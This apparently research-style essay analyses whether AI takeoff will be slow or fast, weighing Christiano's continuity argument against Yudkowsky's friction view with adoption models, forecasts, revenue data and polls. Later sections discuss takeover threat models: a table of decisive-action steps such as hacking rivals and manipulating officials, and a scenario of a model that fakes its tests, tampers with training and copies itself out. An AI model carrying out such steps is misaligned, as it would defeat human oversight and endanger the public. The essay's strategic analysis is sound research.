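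Learning more from each example wouldn't help if there were no examples. Reed also doubts that simulations can supply them. An AI in a data centre can't tell whether its simulated negotiations are teaching it to negotiate unless it has real ones to compare them with. Even in programming, software maintainers would have rejected almost half the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a well-known test. Simulations also can't contain facts that don't exist until people act, such as whether customers will prefer a new product once it's offered to them.

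Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. According to *Lab vs. Life*, they think each round of progress has to wait until people widely use the results of the last one. AI faces another limit in going beyond existing human knowledge, because it would have to run experiments on people and organisations, and societies won't allow those to multiply quickly.

If Reed is right, the asymmetry largely disappears. The obstacles that keep AI out of hospitals and factories also keep developers from collecting the data they need, so *s* rises along with *d*. General superintelligence would come only after weaker AI had been used across the economy for years, which is close to what the continuity argument predicts.

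The evidence from inside the companies doesn't refute Reed. Mathematics and programming both consist of text, and their results are unusually easy to check, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence that the same model could run a factory. METR's estimate covers progress on clearly specified tasks, where he would expect AI to improve by itself. The Rundown AI similarly argues that gains on such tasks may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

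But skills might transfer better than Reed expects. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that an AI superhuman at programming would also develop general abilities, such as planning and managing its own work, and would then need little feedback to learn other jobs. An AI might also learn each job after starting it, as people do. Reed answers that developers can't perfect a method for learning on the job without testing it on varied real problems. This reply seems weaker than the rest of his argument, because developers can already test how quickly a model learns unfamiliar games, software and branches of mathematics.

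Developers may also learn what they need at a much lower level of adoption than the continuity argument requires. Suppose a developer can learn enough about an industry once 2% of its firms use the developer's AI and share their data, but the industry changes visibly only once half use it. If adoption reaches 2% after one year and 50% after six, *s* is one year and *d* is six. The reply then still holds if *g* is under five years. A developer could also pay for access to data or run its own business in the industry. Reed accepts that companies might recreate parts of the economy themselves, though he thinks this would take a lot of time and money.

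Reed's argument also concerns superintelligence in nearly every field, but an AI might not need such broad ability to take a decisive action. Hacking is done through code, and computers can check many of the results quickly. AI could become extremely good at hacking and AI research while remaining poor at selling insurance. Reed's objection is much less reassuring about a dangerous system of that sort than about a general superintelligence. Wide use of AI in insurance also wouldn't necessarily prepare anyone for such a system.

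### What happens if the companies hold back

Slowing AI research gives weaker AI longer to spread. But if researchers can't use AI in their work for a while and then all start at once, the slowdown can also lead to the sudden takeoff that Christiano warned of. If AI is by then good enough to provide a tenfold increase in research work, the whole increase comes at once, instead of building up over months or years as it would have if they had used AI all along. By Cotra's formula, this would roughly triple the rate of discovery as soon as researchers learned to use the agents.

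So far, researchers have not held back in this way. At OpenAI, use of agents grew as they improved during 2026, even though they were still failing at more than half of the 2–4 hour tasks in October, according to the company's figures. Each small improvement in AI could speed up research a little before the next one arrived.

Proposals to limit the pace of AI could change that. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea but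 saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a limit on loss alone would let companies keep improving their models in that stage.

A series of limits that companies get past one at a time should produce smaller jumps than a complete ban that ends on a single day. The size of each jump also depends on how companies use their chips in the meantime. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that they won't leave the chips idle, and the company says discussions of pace should cover how to use computing power freed by new controls. If companies used it to serve customers, weaker AI would have more time to spread and more chips to run on. If they used it to prepare for the end of the limit, the pause would still give the rest of the world some time, but the jump at the end would be larger.

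## Could superintelligence arrive before weaker AI has spread?

The friction reply depends on how *g*, the time from the first intermediate AI to superintelligence, compares with *d*, the time intermediate AI takes to change the world enough to matter. Technologies spread gradually, with some firms adopting at once and others holding out for decades, so weaker AI may have spread only partway when superintelligence arrives. Anyone planning a decisive action needs to know how far it will have spread by then.

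World output has to grow by about 19% a year for four years to pass Christiano's doubling test. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1% growth in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), a Chinese report on the same forecast, gives 3.5% for 2025 and 3.4% for 2027. At 3.1% a year, output would grow by 13% in four years and take about 23 years to double.

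### A worked example

Suppose that a new technology would double output if everyone used it. Suppose also that its use follows the usual S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again as the last holdouts come round. If it takes *T* years to go from 10% to 90% of potential users, the share using it *t* years after the 10% mark is

u = 1 / (1 + 9·e^(−4.39t/T))

and output is 1 + u times what it would be without the technology.

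If the technology takes ten years to spread from 10% to 90% of potential users, it adds at most about 7.5 percentage points to annual growth, when roughly 41% of them have it. If superintelligence arrives three years after the 10% mark, 29% of potential users have the technology, and output has risen by about 18% over those three years. If the technology spread from 10% to 90% in three years instead of ten, 90% would have it by then.

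| | Ten-year spread | Three-year spread |
|---|---|---|
| Peak growth from the technology | 7.5% a year | 25% a year |
| Use three years after the 10% mark | 29% | 90% |
| Rise in output over those three years | 18% | 73% |
| Use three years after the 1% mark | 4% | 45% |
| Rise in output over those three years | 3% | 44% |

The last two rows may be more realistic, since *g* starts when intermediate AI first exists and hardly anyone is using it. A technology with a ten-year spread needs about five and a half years to get from 1% to 10%.

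If ordinary growth adds 3% a year and superintelligence again comes three years after the 10% mark, output in the four years before superintelligence grows by about 36% with the ten-year spread and slightly more than doubles with the three-year spread. So only the faster spread passes Christiano's test. With the ten-year spread, output wouldn't double in any four-year period even if superintelligence never came. To pass the test at that pace, the technology would have to multiply output more than fourfold at full use.

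The formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *T*. If better AI halves both the time to superintelligence and the time firms need to adopt AI, use still reaches just 29%. Shorter deployment lags therefore help the continuity argument only if they fall by a larger proportion than the time to superintelligence.

The example treats AI as one fixed technology, but firms that adopt this year's AI will be offered something better next year. It also assumes that each new user adds the same amount to output. The users with the most to gain may adopt first, which would make the benefits arrive sooner, but bottlenecks can delay most of the benefits until adoption is nearly complete.

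### How long is the gap?

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, in an Open Philanthropy report, is the most detailed attempt to estimate something like *g*. It measures the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable, so it fits the definition of intermediate AI well.

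Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do every task takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as training AI able to do 20% of tasks. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, so doubling a method's efficiency counts the same as doubling the computing power. He then estimates how fast developers will achieve this 10,000-fold increase.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
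|---|---|
| Simple estimate from human investment alone | 8 |
| Fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| The fuller model, with AI helping | 5 |
| Median after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs | 3 |

The model gives a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. Davidson guesses that superintelligence would follow within a year of the 100% point, mainly because AI could then increase the effort going into better training methods more than tenfold. His central estimate of *g* is therefore between three and four years.

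The model assumes no lag between developing an AI and deploying it, so by itself it can't show that weaker AI would transform the economy in those years. But it gives a rough estimate of *s*, the delay friction could add on the way to superintelligence. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI's help cuts the crossing from twelve years to five. If obstacles kept AI out of research and the rest of the economy completely, *g* would be about seven years longer. Leading AI companies already use agents every day, so the actual delay is probably much shorter.

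Davidson also guesses that, if AI is aligned, its actual use will take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, because of ordinary delays, resistance from workers and organisations that AI would replace, and reasonable caution. On an S-shaped curve, this almost exactly matches the ten-year spread in the worked example. Someone who accepts both of his central guesses should therefore expect superintelligence to arrive well before weaker AI has finished spreading.

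He still thought the world was unlikely to look ordinary by the time some AI could disempower humanity. He gave only about a 15% chance that AI would by then be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, outside AI research. This was partly because his model's median date for AI that could do everything was 2043, which left many years for AI that could do a few per cent of cognitive work to earn money.

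### Fast and slow takeoff in the physical world

Cotra measures takeoff differently on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and other physical technology. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make each calendar year.

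On the fast view, AI that can do all AI research improves itself to a far superhuman level within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within days, weeks or months, the AI produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but the process needs machines to take over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on. Progress in physical technology would visibly speed up before AI could do all of science. Even so, the world would become unrecognisable within years.

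The friction reply depends on something close to the fast view, in which a slow factory doesn't delay superintelligence and a few months is too short for most firms to finish a purchase. On the slow view, *s* rises with *d*, and the world visibly begins to change before superintelligence arrives.

She notes that a slower takeoff would probably also start later, so it is a mistake to vary the speed while holding the date fixed. She also suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect AGI very early but AI's effects on the real world very late. They could be right about both dates in the short run and still face the situation Yudkowsky fears if superintelligence arrives between the two.

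### The AI Futures forecasts

The prominent forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's forecasts changed quickly in 2026.

In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that fully automates coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change, forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

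They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. AI at that level would still fall short of superintelligence as defined here, but by Davidson's reasoning the remaining step would probably be short.

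Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. They infer that AI's own contribution makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If recent progress continues in a straight line, one of their methods predicts a superhuman researcher by about July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated paths that match the 1.7-fold speedup.

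These methods agree fairly well, but several of them start from the same METR report. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November was less than 4%. This surprise is a reason both to distrust the model and to check the measurement. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are. If the true figure is 1.1, there was little speed-up for the new forecasts to account for.

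The group's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take about a year and a half instead of the scenario's one year, ending in mid-2029.

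Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected less progress than occurred. AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

Christiano's own reasoning also allows for a short *g*. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he described AI that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to one year. Progress on this path is continuous, and slightly worse AI always comes first, but a year is barely enough time for a hospital to choose a supplier.

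The next table shows what different pairs of estimates imply in the worked example. Each cell gives the rise in output between the 10% mark and the arrival of superintelligence, leaving out ordinary growth.

| Time for use to go from 10% to 90% | Superintelligence after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20% | 73% | 82% |
| 10 years | 4% | 18% | 73% |
| 40 years, roughly as slow as electricity | 1% | 3% | 14% |

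The AI Futures forecasts fall near the first column of the table, and Davidson's central guesses fall near the middle. With a one-year gap, AI produces a boom rather than a doubling even if it spreads through the whole economy in three years, which would be extraordinarily fast. With a ten-year gap, the continuity argument holds up well unless AI spreads about as slowly as electricity did.

### Short timelines can fail the test by themselves

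Kokotajlo expects that takeoff won't count as slow under Christiano's test, for a reason that has little to do with regulation. He thinks output will double within a year or less once superintelligence exists, so for takeoff to count as slow, weaker AI would have to be in wide use long enough to double output first. If superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker AI has little time to do that.

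Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2028 and doubles output during 2029. For a four-year doubling to come first, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. Given growth of 3.5% in 2025 and the IMF's forecasts for 2026 and 2027, it would have to rise by 81% in 2028 alone. If superintelligence instead arrives at the end of 2030, and growth in 2027 matches the forecast, output would have to grow by about 25% a year from 2028 through 2030 to complete a four-year doubling.

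Christiano accepted part of this in advance. When Yudkowsky asked in 2021 whether the prediction would change if everything happened in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano said that a 2025 date would violate some of the prediction's important assumptions and that he wouldn't trust it much in that case. He had pictured an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, in which nobody could easily pull ahead. He added that his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a year.

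A failed test would therefore be weak evidence for Yudkowsky's account of bureaucracy. If *g* is one year, ordinary delays in training staff and connecting software are enough to keep most of the economy from changing in time, even in a country with no licensing laws.

Friction could also make takeoff count as slow under Christiano's test even if the world looked ordinary when superintelligence appeared. If superintelligence had to wait for factories, permits and willing customers, the first one-year doubling of output might come long after it arrived, leaving time for a four-year doubling in between. Meeting the test this way would not support Christiano's conclusion about decisive action, which requires the growth to come before superintelligence.

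### Investment since the 2021 debate

In 2021, Christiano thought the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to rise to hundreds of billions and eventually trillions, largely in the hope of future profit, along with a rush to make more chips. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he thought AI couldn't earn enough to justify the spending unless there was a market that regulators didn't effectively close.

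Christiano was much closer on investment. Revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has grown several-fold since 2021 and now comes mostly from data centres. Anthropic alone has committed $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is 90 times Christiano's figure for a year of AI research in 2021, but it covers many years, and Anthropic may not spend all of it.

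However, he was wrong about Nvidia. He predicted that competitors would wear down its large markup on chips, and he guessed that its lead wouldn't last. In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, its net income was still more than half of its revenue. It has kept a very profitable lead for years, even though rivals could see how much that lead was worth. This counts a little against the continuity argument, which relies on rivals catching up before anyone's lead becomes decisive.

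### Revenue

AI revenue has risen even faster than one might expect from investment. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and went from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for all generative AI.

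Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to an EconoTimes report on the company's filing. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). These figures depend on how companies turn recent sales into an annual rate. In October, earlier figures for OpenAI were corrected downward by more than a quarter (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

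Christiano expected the value of AI to rise gradually in many industries, and it has risen every year without any single product suddenly earning $100 billion. But he badly underestimated AI's value in coding. In 2021 he suggested that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually, which would have brought it to about $320 million by 2026.

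Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in the seven months to the end of July. According to You and Bye, coding agents may have crossed a critical threshold of usefulness in late 2025. Yudkowsky had said that if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated product like Codex, and he was right about where a jump was most likely. Christiano was also right that useful products would come before superintelligence.

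### Output

Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on total output, and so far it has had little. World growth in 2026 is slightly below its 2025 rate, but a war in the Middle East and higher energy prices have held growth down, so the total doesn't isolate AI's contribution. The IMF says that AI investment has increased demand, but that it is not yet clear whether productivity will rise too.

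AI is still too small for its effect to show clearly in total economic output. Its revenue of nearly $200 billion is less than 0.2% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. Users may gain more than they pay, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021, but even a benefit of five times the revenue would be under 1% of output. Growth can vary by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons.

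Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views both allow ordinary growth at this stage. Christiano predicted a year of 10% growth but gave no date for it, so his prediction fails only if a catastrophe comes first. He complained that Yudkowsky couldn't collect on a bet about it until the end of the world.

Both views also allow AI companies to be enormously valuable. Yudkowsky accepted that an industry could find a market regulators hadn't closed, and he imagined AI companions as a $100 billion business. But only Christiano's view required investment and revenue to grow, so such growth should count in its favor, though it is hard to say how much.

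Christiano later proposed a way to measure it. Suppose that, under the fast-takeoff view, AI's yearly impact just before takeoff could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. When revenue reaches $100 billion, it has passed four of the steps, and only a third of those outcomes are still possible. People who hold the slow-takeoff view expected revenue to get that far, so the odds should move threefold in favour of their view.

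Steven Byrnes objected that fast takeoff doesn't imply such a spread of outcomes. His view of how AGI will work doesn't imply anything about how much money other kinds of AI will earn first, just as conservation of energy doesn't determine how quickly a radioactive atom decays. He also thought everyone had known for decades that ordinary AI could support at least a billion-dollar industry. Christiano's surprising claim is that AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars before growth explodes, and revenue is still about a hundred times too small to confirm it.

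Byrnes is right that passing an obvious milestone proves little, and the threefold figure depends on an arbitrary starting range. But Yudkowsky went further than Byrnes by giving regulation as a reason to doubt that AI could attract trillions. The investment boom is evidence against that claim, but it barely affects the case for his prediction about output.

Revenue over the next year or two should be more informative. You and Bye observe that if the leading AI companies kept tripling their revenue every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they don't consider this a reasonable forecast. They think growth depends heavily on whether each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption or adoption of AI as a whole levels off.

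Even if generative AI's revenue tripled every year, that growth would be slow compared with the AI Futures forecasts. Starting from $200 billion a year in August 2026, revenue would be less than $900 billion a year at the end of 2027, or about 0.7% of world output, and would pass $3 trillion only in early 2029. If AI better than top experts arrives before 2028, AI will probably be a huge industry by then but still a small part of the world economy.

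Growth may already be slowing. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose by about 25% in the three months to the end of October, after more than tripling in the first quarter. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, notes that the company's filing warns of a possible sharp slowdown. OpenAI's rate was flat from the end of September to the end of November. Landymore reports that insiders blamed customers' flat spending and their disappointment with the company's new model, GPT-6.2. This suggests that competition and missing capability limited growth more than regulation did. Several quarters of flat revenue across the industry, while AI research inside the companies kept speeding up, would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

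## Does the continuity argument need a visibly changed world?

If superintelligence arrives while AI is still a small part of the world economy, Christiano's doubling test will probably fail. Christiano may now expect this. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, an essay that revisits Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky, reports that Christiano has lowered his probability of a slow takeoff from about two-thirds to 40%.

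But the test was only a way of measuring change. Christiano's conclusion was that nobody will face an ordinary world in which one decisive step settles the outcome, and people who defend it rely on three separate claims about the time just before superintelligence:

- Power has spread. Many firms, agencies and armies already run on AI, so a newcomer can't simply overwhelm them.
- Governments and the public are alert, so they will notice a bid for control and interfere.
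- Rivals have AI nearly as good as the leader's, so they can match or punish what the leader does.

Any one of these three claims, if true, could spoil a lone actor's plan, so the actor has a clear opportunity for decisive action only if all three are false. Friction in deployment limits how much people use AI, and the claims depend on that use to very different degrees.

### Why output is a poor gauge

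Kokotajlo argued in 2020 for focusing on the point of no return instead of world output. This is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and it could come well before any AI does visible harm. Some AI abilities will speed up growth and some will bring the point of no return, each after its own delay. He thinks anyone who expects growth to speed up at around the same time as the point of no return has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar.

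He lists several ways for the point of no return to come first. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay that for a brilliant strategist. Seizing power can also be faster than speeding up a whole economy, which takes new products and factories. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments in a cold war might hoard their best AI, so it wouldn't add to economic output. A hostile AI might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked, which many respected people would already be telling them.

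Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth took off only in the nineteenth century. Christiano objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population, for instance, grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times its rate over the previous 500 years. Kokotajlo accepted that the history supported him less than he had thought, but he kept the rest of the argument. Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, because AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products did.

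Kokotajlo's argument partly supports the continuity argument. In one of his scenarios, deployment takes years, and growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. Before the jump, though, profitable weaker AI and rapid research have alarmed everyone, several developers are close together, and smaller failures have given warning. There is therefore no sharp break between weaker AI and superintelligence, even though growth looks ordinary until the jump.

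He also describes the reverse case, in which a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output later passes the doubling test. Fast growth before superintelligence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for what Christiano wanted to show.

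### How much power will have spread?

Slow deployment weakens the claim about spread the most. On the ten-year adoption curve described earlier, hardly anyone adopts a technology in its first few years. Software and military targeting have moved faster, but most hospitals, builders and ministries would still be working much as they do today when superintelligence arrived.

Christiano doesn't think adoption has to involve many people. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he puts Google at about 1% of the US economy and imagines it and its peers reaching 10–20% before takeoff. Such firms would be powerful, but a lone actor would have to overcome only a handful of them. Power would then be spread widely enough to matter only if the firms stayed independent of one another.

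Slow adoption also leaves more for a dangerous AI to exploit. Christiano (2022) says in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that well-behaved AI can help by consuming the "free energy" that a hostile AI might have used to grow explosively. He presumably means opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as easy profits and unrepaired software flaws. Suppose this year's AI can find the flaws in a hospital's computer system. Next year's AI will find fewer ways in if the hospital installs the repairs within weeks, but if the hospital waits two years for approval, all the flaws will still be there for an intruder to use, since the approval process delays only the repairs.

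Slow deployment does have a small benefit, because a country with few robots and automated weapons gives a hostile AI less to seize. Christiano doubts this would gain much time, because he thinks a world in which AI works only in research is less than a year behind one with killer robots everywhere.

### Alarm without growth

Christiano predicted in a 2018 essay that by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged, "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky responded in September 2021 with the example of Covid. The world was in some sense freaking out about the pandemic, he wrote, yet the Food and Drug Administration still moved at a leisurely pace, and nobody was scrambling to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries mostly had their doses. He argued that politicians have "their own ways of reacting", and that the measures that seem obvious to a worried expert don't come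 up when politicians meet.

He also doubts that alarm grows in proportion to the danger. If someone had flown a small plane into a building before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the world's response would not have been a proportionally smaller version of its response to those attacks.

Opinion polls from autumn 2026 support Christiano's claim that people would be alarmed. World growth was ordinary, but 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In another poll that month, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own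 to harm people. In a further survey, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

People in the United States tell pollsters openly about their fears of AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky had instead pictured the last years as a time when people nervously wondered in private whether he was right, but nobody could say so in public. The alarm evidently doesn't depend on growth. Quinnipiac University introduces its poll results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which people can hear about whether or not their employer uses AI.

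However, people can tell a pollster they are afraid without acting on it, and these polls cover only one country. Respondents also fear different things. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% were more worried about autonomous agents. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of a small demonstration outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph proves little, but more people might turn out if they thought their survival was at stake.

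### Is the alarm any use?

Yudkowsky's comparison holds up better for government action. The public has given governments a fairly clear mandate. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked what the companies should do, 30% said to stop work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% said to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

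It is less clear whom voters would trust to carry this out. Labow reports that 39% think neither party would do a good job handling AI, and only 31% approve of how President Trump is dealing with it.

Governments have acted on AI, but inconsistently. A California law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents took effect in January 2026, a month after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. School bans and California's suit against OpenAI aim to restrict AI, while Europe's delays in regulation and the Pentagon's push for speed do the opposite. Very little of this affects who builds superintelligence or what they do with it. The overall response looks much like the Covid response that Yudkowsky described.

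Christiano partly agrees. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a novel challenge with very large stakes, and in 2022 he wrote that Covid had lowered his confidence. He also thinks there may be no "fire alarm", meaning that most people may not agree the danger is real until it has arrived.

But a government's response can fail to reduce the danger and still ruin a lone actor's plan. In March 2020 the United States barred most travellers from Europe at two days' notice. Whether or not this helped public health, it showed how fast a state can use its cruder powers. A government that feared a coup by an AI company could cut the power to the company's data centres or arrest its managers without understanding the technology. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* makes a related point about developers who hope to use overwhelming power for a limited purpose, such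 as restricting access to powerful computers. Existing states would correctly see that power as a threat to their existence, because it would also let the developers dictate a new world order. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly states would respond.

So even if friction slows deployment, alertness would still be an obstacle to a lone actor, though not a reason to expect good policy. Friction does weaken that obstacle somewhat, because officials who have never used the strongest AI won't know what to look for. They may worry about AI in general but miss the step that matters, especially if the company taking it has kept its best model to itself.

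### Strong systems that few people use

A rival's AI can matter even if it has no customers. Nuclear weapons add almost nothing to economic output, and no country has used one in war since 1945, yet every major power takes them into account in its plans. Anthropic and OpenAI can likewise be constrained by each other's unreleased models, however little hospitals and banks use AI.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for defence because a country can fire its missiles after it is attacked, but a defensive AI may have to be in place beforehand. If a superintelligence attacks through computer networks, a rival's model protects only the machines its owner has already put it to work on, and the attacker may disable the data centre where the model runs. So in a high-friction world, a rival could deter, copy or retaliate, but could protect very little.

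How close rivals stay depends mainly on how smoothly AI progresses. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* judges that Christiano's predictions have held up better than Yudkowsky's in the four years since 2022. Developers train models on many short tasks and people then use them as collaborators, much as Christiano expected. The essay also finds no sharp jump in ability up to the spring of 2026, and the absence of such jumps makes it easier for rivals to keep up. In Epoch AI's tests, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were level at first and then some way apart, and the gap between their unreleased models could be larger.

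Even a small gap could matter if AI is speeding up research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and research runs at ten times its old pace. The leader's advantage then equals 30 months of progress at the old pace, and the rival still needs three months to reach the leader's current level. The rival is close enough to catch up in time only if a decisive action takes the leader more than three months.

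Danger also needn't rise smoothly with ability. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* imagines a model that seems safe under testing, followed by a slightly better one that fakes its tests, tampers with later training and copies itself out of the company. The improvement between them is no bigger than usual. A rival with only the earlier model has AI that is nearly as good but can't do these things.

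Yudkowsky makes a more basic objection. He thinks the winning system could be an odd prototype developed outside the main investment, as the Wright brothers' aircraft was. While other companies were investing billions in better software, only one medium-sized team with a big company's chips was trying to build anything like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. If the winning system emerges in a similar way, spending trillions of dollars on AI wouldn't guarantee anyone else a comparable one. The leading public models are close to each other in ability, which is slight evidence against this, but comparing them wouldn't reveal a secret prototype. The objection would be just as strong if the economy adopted every new model immediately.

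Friction in deployment could still reduce the number of rivals by leaving them with fewer customers, but so far investors' money has kept more than one company at the frontier.

### What an emergency could release

AI abilities that friction has kept out of use are still available, and a frightened government could start using them. In March 2020 the United States relaxed its rules on remote consultations under Medicare, its health insurance for older people. Medicare patients had 52.7 million of these consultations in 2020, up from about 840,000 in 2019, according to the US health department. Doctors already had telephones and video, so they mostly needed permission and a reason to change their habits.

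Better AI can shorten the part of the deployment delay spent on integration, while an emergency shortens the part spent waiting for managers and regulators to decide. If the imaginary retailer with a four-year lag did its integration work ten times as fast, and a crisis forced its decisions through in a month, the delay would fall to under five months. A crisis does much less to speed up tasks limited by biology or construction, such as watching patients in a drug trial or building a power station.

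Five months is short compared with ordinary adoption, but it helps only if people see the danger five months ahead. A government that recognises a bid for control on the day it begins can use only the systems its staff already know. So AI capability that exists but isn't yet in use is a good substitute for wide adoption in a slow crisis, such as a growing military confrontation, but is nearly useless against an attack that lasts a weekend.

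An emergency could also reduce the number of rivals. If the US government responded by taking over all the leading American developers, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of the requisitioned computing centres, several competing companies would become one government project. That project would be the actor best placed to take the decisive action that the alarm was supposed to prevent.

### Friction binds the decisive actor too

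Anyone who attempts a decisive action faces the same friction as everyone else. A company that is six months ahead can't use its lead to build a robot army if the factory permit takes two years. The action has to be finished before rivals catch up or governments step in, so its success depends on how much cooperation it needs.

| Step | Whose cooperation it needs | What friction does |
|---|---|---|
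| Break into rivals' computers | Nobody's | Makes it easier, because owners repair flaws slowly |
| Manipulate officials or voters | Nobody's knowing cooperation | Little |
| Mass-produce robots or weapons | Suppliers, power companies, planning authorities | Adds years |
| Secure everyone's computers against a hostile AI | Every owner's | Adds years |

Friction holds back a scrupulous actor more than a ruthless one, because most of the steps that avoid it are crimes or deceptions, while the protective step in the table needs more cooperation than any other.

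Yudkowsky thinks a scrupulous developer would need a dangerously powerful AI to get around institutions. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says that quickly taking over the world or radically transforming it, despite bureaucratic resistance, would take a very capable AI. Such an AI would improve itself out of its makers' control if they failed to keep it correctable. He thinks sensible developers would not use it just to transform the economy. They would wait until they could do something that keeps the world from ending.

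In his own example of AI loosening the rules, a group uses an advanced language model on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few rich countries to support open borders and more housing, and world output doubles in four years. He offers this as science fiction, but it illustrates why a developer would find it difficult to act alone and safely. An AI that respects institutions is too slow, and one that can manipulate a whole electorate is hard to trust.

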